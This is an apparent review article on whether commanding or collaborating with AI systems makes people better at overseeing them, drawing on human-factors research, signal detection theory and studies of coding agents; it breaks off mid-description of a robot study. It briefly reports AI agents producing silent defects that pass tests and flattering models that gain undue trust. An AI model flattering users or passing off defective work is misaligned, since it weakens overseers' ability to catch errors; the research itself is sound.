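# Commanding or collaborating with AI: which stance produces better human oversight

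## What human oversight requires and what the two stances are

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors an AI system's work and can detect, correct or stop its errors. Some people command the system by setting a goal, giving an instruction, and approving or rejecting the result. Others collaborate with it, sharing the task and arguing over proposals. Engineers and psychologists have studied how people supervise machines for decades, at first in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories. They now also study people who supervise language models (the systems behind chatbots) and agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own. Whether commanding or collaborating makes a person better at catching the machine's mistakes remains in dispute.

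Suppose a manager has to approve a department's budget for next year, which an AI system has drafted from last year's accounts. The draft's only mistake is that it includes twelve months of payments for a maintenance contract that ends in June.

A manager who commands an AI writes one instruction (draft the budget and hold total growth to 3%), goes to a meeting, and comes back to a spreadsheet of sixty lines. The manager sends back two lines that look high, gets lower figures, and signs the budget.

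A manager who collaborates spends the afternoon building the budget with the AI. The AI proposes a travel figure, and the manager objects that nobody flies to the spring conference any more. The AI lowers the figure and suggests moving the money to training. The manager asks why, hears the reasons, accepts half of the suggestion, and then signs the budget.

Comparing the two stances requires a measurable definition of oversight and a description of each stance that doesn't assume which one works better. Without these, we have only plausible stories, in which either manager could catch the contract or miss it. The commanding manager might catch it by reading the sheet fresh, with no pride invested in it, but might also skim sixty tidy lines. The collaborating manager might catch it by knowing where the figures came from, but might also spend an afternoon arguing about travel, never check the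 maintenance line, and come to feel that the whole budget is their own work.

### What oversight consists of

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists similar activities, including monitoring, validating, intervening and overriding.

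Human oversight requires both monitoring and intervening. A manager who spots the contract error cannot correct the budget without the power to change it, and a manager who can reject anything has no grounds for doing so if they have never seen the contract.

Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring further into whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether they read it correctly. Each can go wrong separately in the budget. The end date may be in a folder that the spreadsheet doesn't link to. The manager may have the folder open but not look at the date. Or the manager may see the twelve payments and assume that someone renewed the contract. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some workable action has to exist at that moment.

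A signature alone meets none of these requirements. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, calls oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm (EDPS, 2025).

For a comparison of stances, three parts of oversight matter most, because researchers can put numbers on them.

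Human oversight requires sustained attention. People detect fewer rare events the longer they monitor, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Experimenters measure it by comparing how many of these events a person detects early and late in a session.

Another is error detection. The usual method is the seeded error, a mistake that experimenters plant to see whether the overseer finds it.

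The last is appropriate skepticism, which means doubting AI output where it is likely to be wrong and accepting it where it is likely to be right. A test of it must include correct outputs as well as faulty ones, because someone who doubts everything will flag every planted error.

A person's sense of having checked is a poor substitute for any of these. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short Python functions with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but still passed the tests the researchers supplied. Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5.

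The researchers therefore separate perceived oversight (how well people think they checked) from behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they dealt with the defect). The three differed widely. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond running the compulsory tests, such as trying an example or asking the agent to look again, but most of that activity did not end in a working fix. At least one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes, so the miss rate might be lower in real work, but low stakes would not explain why the people who missed defects felt so sure of themselves.

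### Telling suspicion from discernment

The standard way to measure how well a checker performs comes from signal detection theory, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence, such as whether a scan shows disease or a defendant is guilty. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

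Every output is either wrong or right, and the overseer either flags it or lets it pass. Flagging a wrong output is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Flagging a right output is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection, meaning that the overseer correctly rejected the idea that something was wrong.

In this theory, each output gives the overseer an impression of wrongness, which varies in strength and is partly random. Wrong outputs give stronger impressions on average, but a correct output sometimes looks worse than a wrong one. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the overseer tells the two apart. It is the distance between the average impression from wrong outputs and the average from correct ones, in standard deviations. The overseer also has to choose a cut-off and flag any output that gives a stronger impression. The position of that cut-off is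 the response bias, or criterion, written c.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags. Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. When the overseer is looking for wrong outputs, a negative c means the overseer leans toward flagging outputs, and a positive c means the overseer leans toward letting them pass.

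Now give two reviewers the same 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False alarms | 27 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Hit rate (H) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 + 0.52 ≈ 1.4 | 0 + 2.01 ≈ 2.0 |
| Criterion (c) | about −0.2 | about +1.0 |

Reviewer B is better than A at telling flawed work from sound work, even though A catches more errors. A is more suspicious and raised 35 flags to get 8 hits, and the other 27 flags landed on sound work. B has a d′ of 2.0, so if B lowered the cut-off until the hits also reached 8 of 10, the theory predicts about 11 false alarms, against A's 27.

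B needs to flag more readily, and different instructions or incentives might help. A needs better information or more knowledge of the subject, because telling A to be more or less careful would only trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse.

It doesn't follow that B is the one to hire. As things stand B lets five errors through and A lets two through. A's 25 extra false alarms buy three extra catches, so A does less damage whenever one missed error costs more than about eight false alarms. For a budget that may be false, and for a drug dose it is probably true. (The figures are also rough. With only 10 wrong outputs, one more catch would move B's d′ by about 0.25, which is worth remembering wherever a study plants only a handful of errors.)

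The percentage of correct judgments doesn't show any of this. A judged 71 of the 100 outputs correctly and B judged 93, but a reviewer who approved everything unread would score 90, well above A. The encyclopedia entry illustrates the same point with two imaginary people in a memory test who both have a d′ of 2.0. One scores 84% correct and the other 74%, only because the second says "yes" more readily.

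Sensitivity and bias do move separately in experiments. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. A control group worked alone. Three groups received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and two of these also received extra material such as explanations. A fifth group could explore the evidence with AI help but received no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. However, all three recommendation groups had a lower cut-off than the control group, by 0.19 to 0.34 on the c scale, meaning they needed less evidence to declare a theme present. The fifth group's cut-off stayed close to the control group's. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but the same shift in cut-off as everyone else. Benk and Miller varied the kind of help and did not have people command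 or collaborate in any full sense, but their result suggests that comparing the two stances on accuracy alone could miss a difference in bias.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme case, though its overseers were language models, not people. Five models audited restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Each recommendation and its evidence stayed the same, while the assistant's account of how it had checked its work became increasingly detailed. The models caught nearly every error throughout (99.3% with no account, 100% with the most detailed), but the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Judged only by the errors it caught, this model would have looked like an excellent auditor.

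### What "commanding" and "collaborative" run together

In the commanding stance, the person sets goals and gives orders, the AI carries them out, and the person approves or rejects the result. In the collaborative stance, the person and the AI share the work or the decisions, exchange reasons and revise each other's proposals. These labels are useful shorthand, but each combines several features. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which surveys earlier research on people and agents, lists studies that sort interactions by how involved the human is, by how people divide their time between activities, and by how initiative is split between person and system. These can vary separately, so a study that changes one may not change the others. Comparing the two stances likewise requires separating the role label, who decides, the pattern of exchange, and tone.

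The role label is what people call the AI or present it as, such as a tool, an employee or a teammate. A company can change the label without changing the software.

Who decides is a design choice. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. For each role, they ask the same agent, with the same tools, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

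The model is equally capable whether the user is an operator, a collaborator or a consultant. An operator plans the research, and the agent helps on demand, for example by suggesting search terms or summarising a report. A collaborator directly edits a plan the agent has drafted, and the two divide the tasks. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the work. The user can comment and ask for changes but may have no way to edit the output or take over the work.

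The commanding stance covers more than one of these roles. An operator makes nearly every decision, while an approver decides little beyond whether to approve, but both give orders that the AI carries out. Their oversight jobs are very different because the operator sees the work take shape and the approver mostly doesn't. So the claim that commanding leads to poor checking could be true of approvers but not of operators.

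The pattern of exchange is whether the person gives one order or goes back and forth over many turns. It is the easiest dimension to count because it shows up in usage logs. In its March 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, sorts conversations into five types, including "directive", "feedback loop" and "task iteration". In an earlier report in the series, Anthropic found that people were learning, iterating on a task or getting feedback in just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer product. Traffic through its programming interface, where other software calls the model, was mostly automated.

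Such counts are weak evidence of who is deciding, and weaker evidence of who is checking. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a long session can be mindless when the user's replies amount to "yes," "no," or "this did not work, fix this." An agent that keeps sending approval prompts, each asking to allow one specific action, also produces many turns, but the person answering them is still only commanding.

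Tone is how polite, warm and agreeable the exchange is. It varies independently of the rest, so a manager can be polite to a system that has no say in decisions, and partners who share every decision can be curt with each other. Tone may still affect checking. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which people preferred flattering models to less flattering ones and trusted them more, and to an argument that agreeable, frictionless chat removes the resistance that independent judgment needs. If that is right, a friendly AI could weaken oversight under either stance.

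The manager with the budget might call the AI "my analyst", exchange thirty friendly messages with it, and make every decision alone. The label and tone resemble working with a colleague, but this is command because only the manager decides. If a researcher compares this manager with one who types a single order into a "budgeting tool", three or four things vary at once, and the researcher can't tell which of them produced any difference in the errors that the managers caught.

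A person can command AI as a tool or as a subordinate, and the label can matter. Someone who operates a tool tends to regard the output as their own work. If a spreadsheet adds up the wrong column, the person who wrote the formula made the mistake. A manager who receives a subordinate's work assumes that the subordinate has checked it, and may also assume that the subordinate will share the blame for errors. People may review another's work more critically than their own, or they may be less careful because they think it has already been checked. An experiment on AI "employees" bears on this question.

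Agents make the problem worse. Dissanayake and colleagues describe a mismatch between authorship and responsibility, in which users have to answer for code they neither wrote nor closely followed.

People also switch stance partway through a job. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise software agents and found four kinds of oversight work. In a priori control, which is close to pure command, the developer configures the agent before giving it a task. In co-planning, the developer and agent work out the plan together. In real-time monitoring, the developer watches the agent as it runs, and in post hoc review, the developer inspects what it made. The interviews show that stance depends on the stage of the work at least as much as on the person, but we can't tell from them how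 common each kind of oversight is elsewhere, because 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same large company as the researchers.

### Four ways that checking goes wrong

Much of the argument between the stances turns on four terms from psychology and human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

Complacency means checking a usually reliable system less than its actual error rate warrants. A manager who skims the twelfth budget because the first eleven were fine is complacent only if the twelfth is likely enough to contain errors that it needs a closer check. Dissanayake and colleagues saw something like complacency form very quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at most.

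Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on its lack of warnings, instead of looking for evidence oneself. A manager shows it by accepting twelve payments because the AI entered twelve, or by never opening the contracts folder because the AI raised no warning. Complacency concerns how much a person checks, whereas automation bias concerns what the person accepts as evidence, so someone can spend an hour checking a budget and still show automation bias. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, this duty begins on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

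The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who watch a system do work they used to do. Mitchell and colleagues trace the worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an irony of automation in which operators get less practice as a system becomes more capable, and so are less prepared when it fails. A manager who hasn't built a budget for three years may no longer know that a contract ends in June, and won't recover that knowledge however carefully they read the final budget.

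Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, as when people pull less hard on a rope in a team than by themselves. When two reviewers check the same work, each may assume that the other will catch the mistake. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they tried out their framework on a hiring system. Writing down who was responsible for what showed that two official overseers, both human, might each leave the job to the other. A manager who spends an afternoon building a budget with an AI may also come to rely on it to catch mistakes, even if the AI has never looked at the contract.

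## The case for a commanding stance

Engineers studied how people command machines long before chatbots. In the 1970s, Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on remotely operated undersea vehicles. He used the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which a computer does the moment-to-moment work, such as holding a depth, while a person gives it goals and steps in from time to time. Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from what happened.

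By that standard, the manager who set a 3% ceiling for the budget and went to a meeting is a poor example of command. That manager planned and instructed, then skipped the monitoring. Anyone who defends the commanding stance is defending a job with monitoring in it. (Whether people who give orders really do keep monitoring is a separate question, and a less comfortable one for the defence.)

The same instruction can leave a person with very different powers. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-level scale of automation, which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reproduces and criticises in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting, at level 7 it acts and then reports, and at level 10 it ignores the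 person altogether. The budget manager works at level 5, because no money moves without a signature. Suppose the company changed the system so that the draft took effect on Friday unless the manager objected. The manager's instruction would be the same, but the budget would now take effect even if the manager forgot to look at it.

Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens later also split automation into stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This helps locate the weakness in the manager's position. The manager's signature controls whether the budget goes ahead, but the AI made its mistake much earlier, while gathering information, when it read last year's accounts instead of the contract.

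### Powerful tools, not teammates

Shneiderman objects that the ten-level scale treats any increase in automation as a loss of human control, and he measures the two separately. *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022) gives the example of a digital camera. Its software sets the aperture and focus and reduces the effect of hand shake, while the photographer chooses the composition and when to take the picture. Automation and control are both high, and he wants designers to aim for that combination in complex, poorly understood tasks.

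He doesn't want people to control everything. An airbag has to fire before anyone could approve it. People with too much control can make deadly mistakes, which is why some railways have systems that stop drivers from taking curves too fast. His most serious warning, though, is about excessive automation in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. Its designers fed an automatic system from a single sensor and believed the system could not fail. They left it out of the manual, and nobody trained the pilots to override it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) also warns against both dangers, which it calls over-control and over-automation.

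Shneiderman also asks designers to stop portraying AI as an intelligent teammate and to describe tool-like appliances ("supertools") and remotely operated devices ("tele-bots") instead. One tele-bot is the Da Vinci surgical robot, which makes precise movements in hard-to-reach parts of the body while a surgeon guides it from a console. Its manufacturer insists that the surgeon performs the surgery. Shneiderman doesn't mind if users call their computers teammates, but he thinks designers who believe it build worse machines.

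*Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from Shneiderman's 2021 book, describes a team whose rescue robot interpreted its own video and sent the operators text messages about what it was "seeing". The video itself would have given them more information sooner. People report to each other in words, so a designer who thinks of the robot as a teammate may build it to do the same. This weakens oversight, because an operator who gets only the text can't check the robot's interpretation against the video.

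The excerpt also quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who wrote that "robots fail as teammates." They argued in 2007 that robots, unlike members of a human team, have no understanding of what their teammates know and intend, and no sense of themselves as members. Calling a robot a teammate encourages people to expect it to perform as a human would in the same role, and they react badly when it doesn't.

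Part of Groom and Nass's argument is out of date. A language model can now explain a plan and revise it in response to an objection, which the robots of 2007 could not. But it still doesn't lose its job if it gets a budget wrong. Their argument also differs from the usual worry about AI colleagues, which is that people will trust them too much. Groom and Nass predict disappointment, and a disappointed person may reject sound work along with the bad. Both could happen, even to the same person at different times, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

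In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023) argue against describing machines as collaborators, because collaboration assumes parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentions and moral responsibility. In their view, machines are heteronomous, meaning that at least one human being always chose their ends, though they may have a lot of freedom over means.

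That human being may not be the one using the system. Robbins and colleagues point out that most people's AI "co-workers" will probably belong to their employer, whose interests may differ from theirs. Our manager may feel fully in command of the budget system even though the finance department has already configured it to carry every existing supplier forward. This argument is about honesty and dignity, not directly about catching errors. But a manager who remembers that other people set the system's purposes has a reason to ask how those purposes shaped the draft, and calling the system a "collaborator" makes that question easy to forget.

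### Does giving orders help a person check?

None of these writers set out to show that commanders find more mistakes. Their arguments do suggest some reasons why commanders might.

An order gives the checker a standard. The manager wrote down 3% before seeing any figures, so the draft didn't influence the target, and checking the budget against it takes one calculation. A manager who negotiated the budget has no fixed target to check it against. The targets changed all afternoon, often for good reasons, and the finished budget is bound to match the manager's opinions because the manager formed them while making it.

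However, an order contains only what the person thought to put in it. If twelve maintenance payments fit under a 3% ceiling, the draft passes. The ceiling may even do harm if a manager takes a total below it as a sign that the rest is fine. A requirement can also go unchecked. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the silent defects survived, although each broke a requirement. So an order helps with errors that the person both anticipated and tests for, which is a real benefit but a much smaller one than having a standard to check against might suggest.

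Command is also supposed to keep responsibility entirely with people. Shneiderman notes that computers are never liable or accountable, and that the US Air Force renamed its "unmanned" drones "remotely piloted" to make clear who is responsible for them. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that people must therefore be able to anticipate what their automation will do, because they, not the machine, are responsible for it. He also wants AI systems to keep logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that people can reconstruct failures and near misses.

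Responsibility gives a person a motive to check but doesn't give them the means. The 737 MAX pilots, for example, were responsible for their aircraft but had never read about the system that brought it down. Logs help the next overseer more than the current one, because investigators mostly read them after something has gone wrong.

Philosophers also disagree about whether giving orders leaves the supervisor as the only agent. *Instrumental Robots* recounts Sven Nyholm's argument that current AI has "supervised agency", which he counts as a form of acting together. He therefore looks to theories of shared responsibility to decide who is to blame. If Nyholm is right, a supervisor who is in charge of an AI is still collaborating with it.

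The last reason is that a person who sees the AI as a tool under orders should find it easier to reject its output. Sending back a colleague's work is socially difficult because the colleague may be hurt and may remember it, but someone using a tool doesn't have that worry.

Old evidence suggests that computers can acquire a social claim of this kind. In an experiment with 56 people, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996, *Can computers be teammates?*) varied whether the person and the computer shared a team identity, and whether the person was told that the two were interdependent. People who were told this treated the computer as part of their team, were more open to its influence and conformed more to what it told them. A shared identity alone had no such effect.

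This supports the idea that partnership leads to deference, but it also gives reason to doubt that command will prevent it. Dependence caused the deference in the experiment, and a commander can depend on a system as heavily as a partner does. The manager who went to a meeting, for example, depended on the system completely.

People accept bad output out of complacency and automation bias as well as politeness. Complacency and automation bias also occur with alarms and gauges, which nobody regards as colleagues. Shneiderman concedes that fatigue, distraction and complacency can erode the vigilance that life-critical work needs, and suggests that AI could alert operators and give them feedback on their performance. Giving more orders would not obviously help, since people who must approve every step tend to stop reading what they approve.

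### Calling a play

A commander who sees only the finished product will struggle to check it. Engineers have worked on this problem for more than twenty years, and their best-known solution is the delegation interface, a control system modelled on how a supervisor assigns work to people.

A good supervisor can give an experienced assistant a whole project in one sentence, or dictate exactly how to do one risky step and leave the rest open. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, wanted machines to accept orders with the same range of detail. They replaced the single "level of automation" with a pattern of roles and permissions that can vary by task.

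This only works if the person and the machine divide up the job in the same way, so the design includes a shared hierarchy of tasks, with the whole mission at the top, its phases below, and single actions at the bottom. Miller and Parasuraman call their system Playbook, after the book of plays that a sports team rehearses. A captain can call a complicated manoeuvre in two words because everyone on the team already knows what they mean. Miller and Parasuraman describe a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions. Miller, Funk and colleagues had earlier proposed the idea in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (2002), for settings where one person or a few people must run many vehicles at once.

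Suppose an operator with this kind of interface is using four drones to search for a missing hiker. The work would go roughly as follows.

1. The operator calls a play by name, such as "search the valley". In the shared hierarchy this already breaks down into flying to the valley, dividing up the ground, sweeping it and returning.
2. The operator adds constraints at whatever level of detail matters. They might require two drones to sweep the river and forbid all four to cross the ridge, and say nothing about how to get there.
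3. The software fills in what the operator left open, such as routes and altitudes. It has to respect the constraints, or report that no plan can satisfy them.
4. The operator looks over the plan, opens the branches that seem doubtful, and changes the constraints or approves.
5. While the drones fly, the operator can redirect a single one, alter a whole phase or call a different play.

The second and fourth steps are the valuable ones for oversight. The operator can set a standard for the river sweep without setting one for everything, and can inspect the plan at that same level of detail before anything happens. If the budget system worked like this, a play called "roll last year forward" might contain a branch called "renew contracts". A manager who opened the branch would see the maintenance contract on the list and might remember that it ends in June.

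That depends on someone having built the branch. A play also reflects its designers' view of how the job normally goes, which may only roughly fit the situation. Researchers working on Playbook have worried about this too, and in a series of experiments they examined whether complacency, automation bias or lack of practice hurts performance when no available play quite suits the conditions.

Playbook is also less purely commanding than it sounds. The software drafts a plan and the operator revises it, which resembles the collaborating manager's afternoon on the budget. But Playbook's software never argues about the operator's constraints, and either works within them or reports that it can't.

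### Who should adjust the automation

An interface like this is *adaptable*, meaning the person decides how much the automation does and can change that during the work. *Adaptive* automation changes by itself, for example by taking over a task when the operator seems overloaded. Miller and Parasuraman say that adaptable automation can improve people's awareness of the situation, balance their workload and raise overall performance. Awareness should improve because people are more likely to know what the machine is doing if they decided it. But deciding is also work, and people have to do it when they are busiest.

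Researchers first tested the delegation idea in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which one person supervises a team of robots. Participants could call automated plays, steer robots by hand, or do both, and the interface that allowed both improved the team's performance. The game was simple, and the researchers called the evidence initial. Winning is also evidence only that a person directed the robots well, not that they would notice a robot doing something wrong.

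Giving the person sole control isn't always best. In another experiment, participants supervised a large team of simulated robots searching the wilderness for a missing person. The experimenters varied who could change how independently the robots acted: the supervisor alone, the robots alone, or either. The search went best when either could, regardless of the supervisor's workload or expertise. This result counts against strict command, though the experimenters again scored the search and not the detection of errors. The robots in these studies also did narrow jobs whose success was easy to see, whereas errors in a budget or a computer program can go unnoticed for months.

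### What people bring to the orders they give

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides evidence about commanding language models from a much larger and messier source. It analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had a model read each transcript, list the meaningful decisions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). This division is close to supervisory control, although Claude still made nearly a third of the planning decisions.

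The same method rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, as distinct from programming skill, on a scale from novice to expert. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never programmed in Python but counts as an expert because they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the case it mishandles at the end of the month.

| | Novice | Higher expertise |
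|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per prompt | about 5 | about 12 (expert) |
| Words of output per prompt | about 600 | about 3,200 (expert) |
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Troubled sessions that the user abandoned | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

The success and abandonment rates compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of user, so experts' better results aren't merely due to choosing easier jobs. Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels. Occupation mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because they have practice directing others,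 or only because they are more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

These results fit the weakness in the argument from standards. If an order covers only what its author thought to include, people who know the subject should write better orders, and they do seem to get better results. In the budget, someone who knows that contracts end can easily give the instruction "leave out any contract that ends during the year", but a novice wouldn't know to ask for that.

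The figures don't prove, however, that commanders catch errors. The expertise rating depends on how precisely users frame their directions, what they ask Claude to verify, and whether they correct Claude or Claude corrects them, so people are rated as experts partly because they direct and check well. "Verified" success requires evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation, but code with a silent defect like those Dissanayake and colleagues planted could meet all of these criteria. Anthropic couldn't observe what happened to the code afterwards. It also didn't compare people who gave orders with people who shared the decisions, so the study is clearer evidence for knowing your subject than for taking command.

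Expertise may even make checking harder in one respect. An expert's typical prompt produces about five times as much text as a novice's, so the people best able to spot mistakes also have the most to read after each prompt.

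## The case for a collaborative stance

People who favour collaboration argue that command has a weakness, because a machine can carry out its orders while giving no sign of trouble. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes how an aircraft's automation can compensate for uneven lift caused by ice on the wings without alerting the crew. The pilots may notice nothing until the automation is near its limits, and then take over too late or unprepared. According to the paper, this general problem has featured in several aviation accidents and incidents.

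The pilots were nominally in command of the aircraft throughout. They could have switched off the automation but had no reason to. A human co-pilot who was struggling with the controls would probably have told them.

### Automation as a team player

Klein and colleagues first asked what people need from each other in a joint task, and then how much of it a machine could provide. The participants enter what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work toward shared goals and to warn the others if they can't go on. They must be able to predict one another's actions and redirect one another when conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that let them understand each other's signals.

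Common ground takes effort even between people. During an Army exercise that researchers watched, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of the staff had noticed it, and called that person to make sure.

Suppose the AI drafting our manager's budget has no access to the contracts folder. Under the Basic Compact, it would tell the manager about this instead of copying last year's payments without comment.

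Designers usually deal with silent automation by adding an alarm that sounds when a reading crosses a threshold. Klein and colleagues object that an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to sound too early or too late. People on a good team judge from the situation what a colleague needs to notice, and they keep interruptions down because coordination takes everyone's time.

The researchers had doubts about their own programme. In 2004 they thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into the agreements people make with each other, though machines might eventually join a team in the way a young child or a novice can. This is now partly out of date, since language models can discuss goals and propose changes to a plan. The researchers also worried that the more a system adapts to its user, the harder it may be for the user to predict. That worry has held up better, and it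 matters for oversight because people can't oversee a partner well if they don't know what to expect from it.

### Observable, predictable and directable

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned these ideas into a method for engineers. They criticise supervisory control for treating teamwork as dividing up tasks. In real work, each party can rarely complete its own list of tasks without coordinating with the others.

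Johnson and colleagues' central idea is interdependence, by which they mean the relationships that people and machines rely on to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the work can't happen without them. A cargo car, for instance, can't move without an engine. Others are soft, meaning each party could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning, a progress report or a remark that it has started to rain. The researchers have observed that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies.

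Most oversight is soft in this sense. The AI can finish the budget without anyone looking at the contracts, and the budget will look as complete as if someone had.

To support interdependence, each party must be observable, predictable and directable. Observability means others can see and interpret the relevant parts of its status and what it knows about the task. Predictability means they can rely on its likely actions when planning their own. Directability means they can influence what it does through commands, suggestions and warnings. These requirements apply to both people and machines, so a machine should also be able to follow what the person is doing and sometimes steer them.

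An engineer who used the method on the budget system would go through these steps.

1. Break the job into small tasks and list what each one requires. Entering contract payments requires the contracts' end dates.
2. Choose who would perform each task and who could support them, then try other arrangements.
3. Rate the performer's ability and the supporter's possible contribution. The AI can enter contract payments, but not with perfect reliability. The manager could make the result more reliable.
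4. Wherever support would help, decide what each party needs to see, predict and direct. Here the screen might show each contract's end date beside its payments.

Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little, so designers should aim to provide only enough to support the relationship.

Defenders of command could accept nearly all of this, since they too want operators to see what a machine is doing. The remaining dispute is whether the machine should also take part in the decision and be allowed to question a plan and propose another.

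### How working together could expose mistakes

Even a well-designed partnership might be no better at catching errors. The argument that it would be better has three premises, and each holds only under certain conditions.

The manager who does part of the work will probably keep their knowledge of it fresh and so avoid the out-of-the-loop problem. But this works best for the parts they do themselves, since working on travel costs doesn't teach them about maintenance contracts.

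An experiment shows how easily people lose track of the rest. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012), 24 students collected coloured blocks in a simulation, each moving their own character and giving orders to a software agent that worked alongside them. The researchers varied how much one order covered, from a single step, such as entering a room, to the entire job. The agent never made a mistake, but it reported only that it had finished a task.

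As the agent's autonomy rose, the students had less to manage but also knew less about what it was doing or would do next. At the highest level, the agent got in the student's way far more often than at any other level, and the two wasted more time carrying the same colour of block. Completion times didn't differ significantly. When asked which team performed best, 63% of the students chose the one with the second-highest level of autonomy and only 17% chose the one with the highest.

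All the students did part of the work at every level, but at the highest level they still lost track of their partner. Every level was also a form of command, so the experiment can't show whether a more talkative partner would have helped. Joe, O'Hara and colleagues similarly warn in *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* that poorly designed collaboration with automation often leads to lack of vigilance, complacency and loss of skills, the same problems that people blame on command.

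Exchanging reasons should also expose errors. Suppose the manager asks why maintenance costs the same as last year, and the AI replies that last year's accounts show twelve payments. The manager can tell from this answer that the AI never consulted the contract, even without knowing when the contract ends. This seems to me the best of the three premises, because the AI's reason shows which evidence is missing.

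It still depends on the manager asking about that line and on the AI's stated reason matching how it produced the figure. A plausible reason can also lead someone to drop a correct doubt.

Finally, an AI treated as a partner can object to a bad order. If the manager tells it to renew every existing contract, an obedient system will do so, while a partner might reply that one of them ends in June. This helps when the person giving the order has overlooked something, but when the AI is wrong, its objection is one more wrong claim that the person has to resist.

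### A robot that argued for its own plan

*A study measuring the impact of shared decision making* (Azhar and Sklar, 2016) compared the two stances more directly than most research has. Sixty people, nearly all undergraduates, played a treasure hunt with two robots, one at a time. They commanded one robot and collaborated with the other, and half the participants started with each. Twenty-seven people worked with physical robots in an arena they couldn't see, and the other 33 worked with simulated ones.

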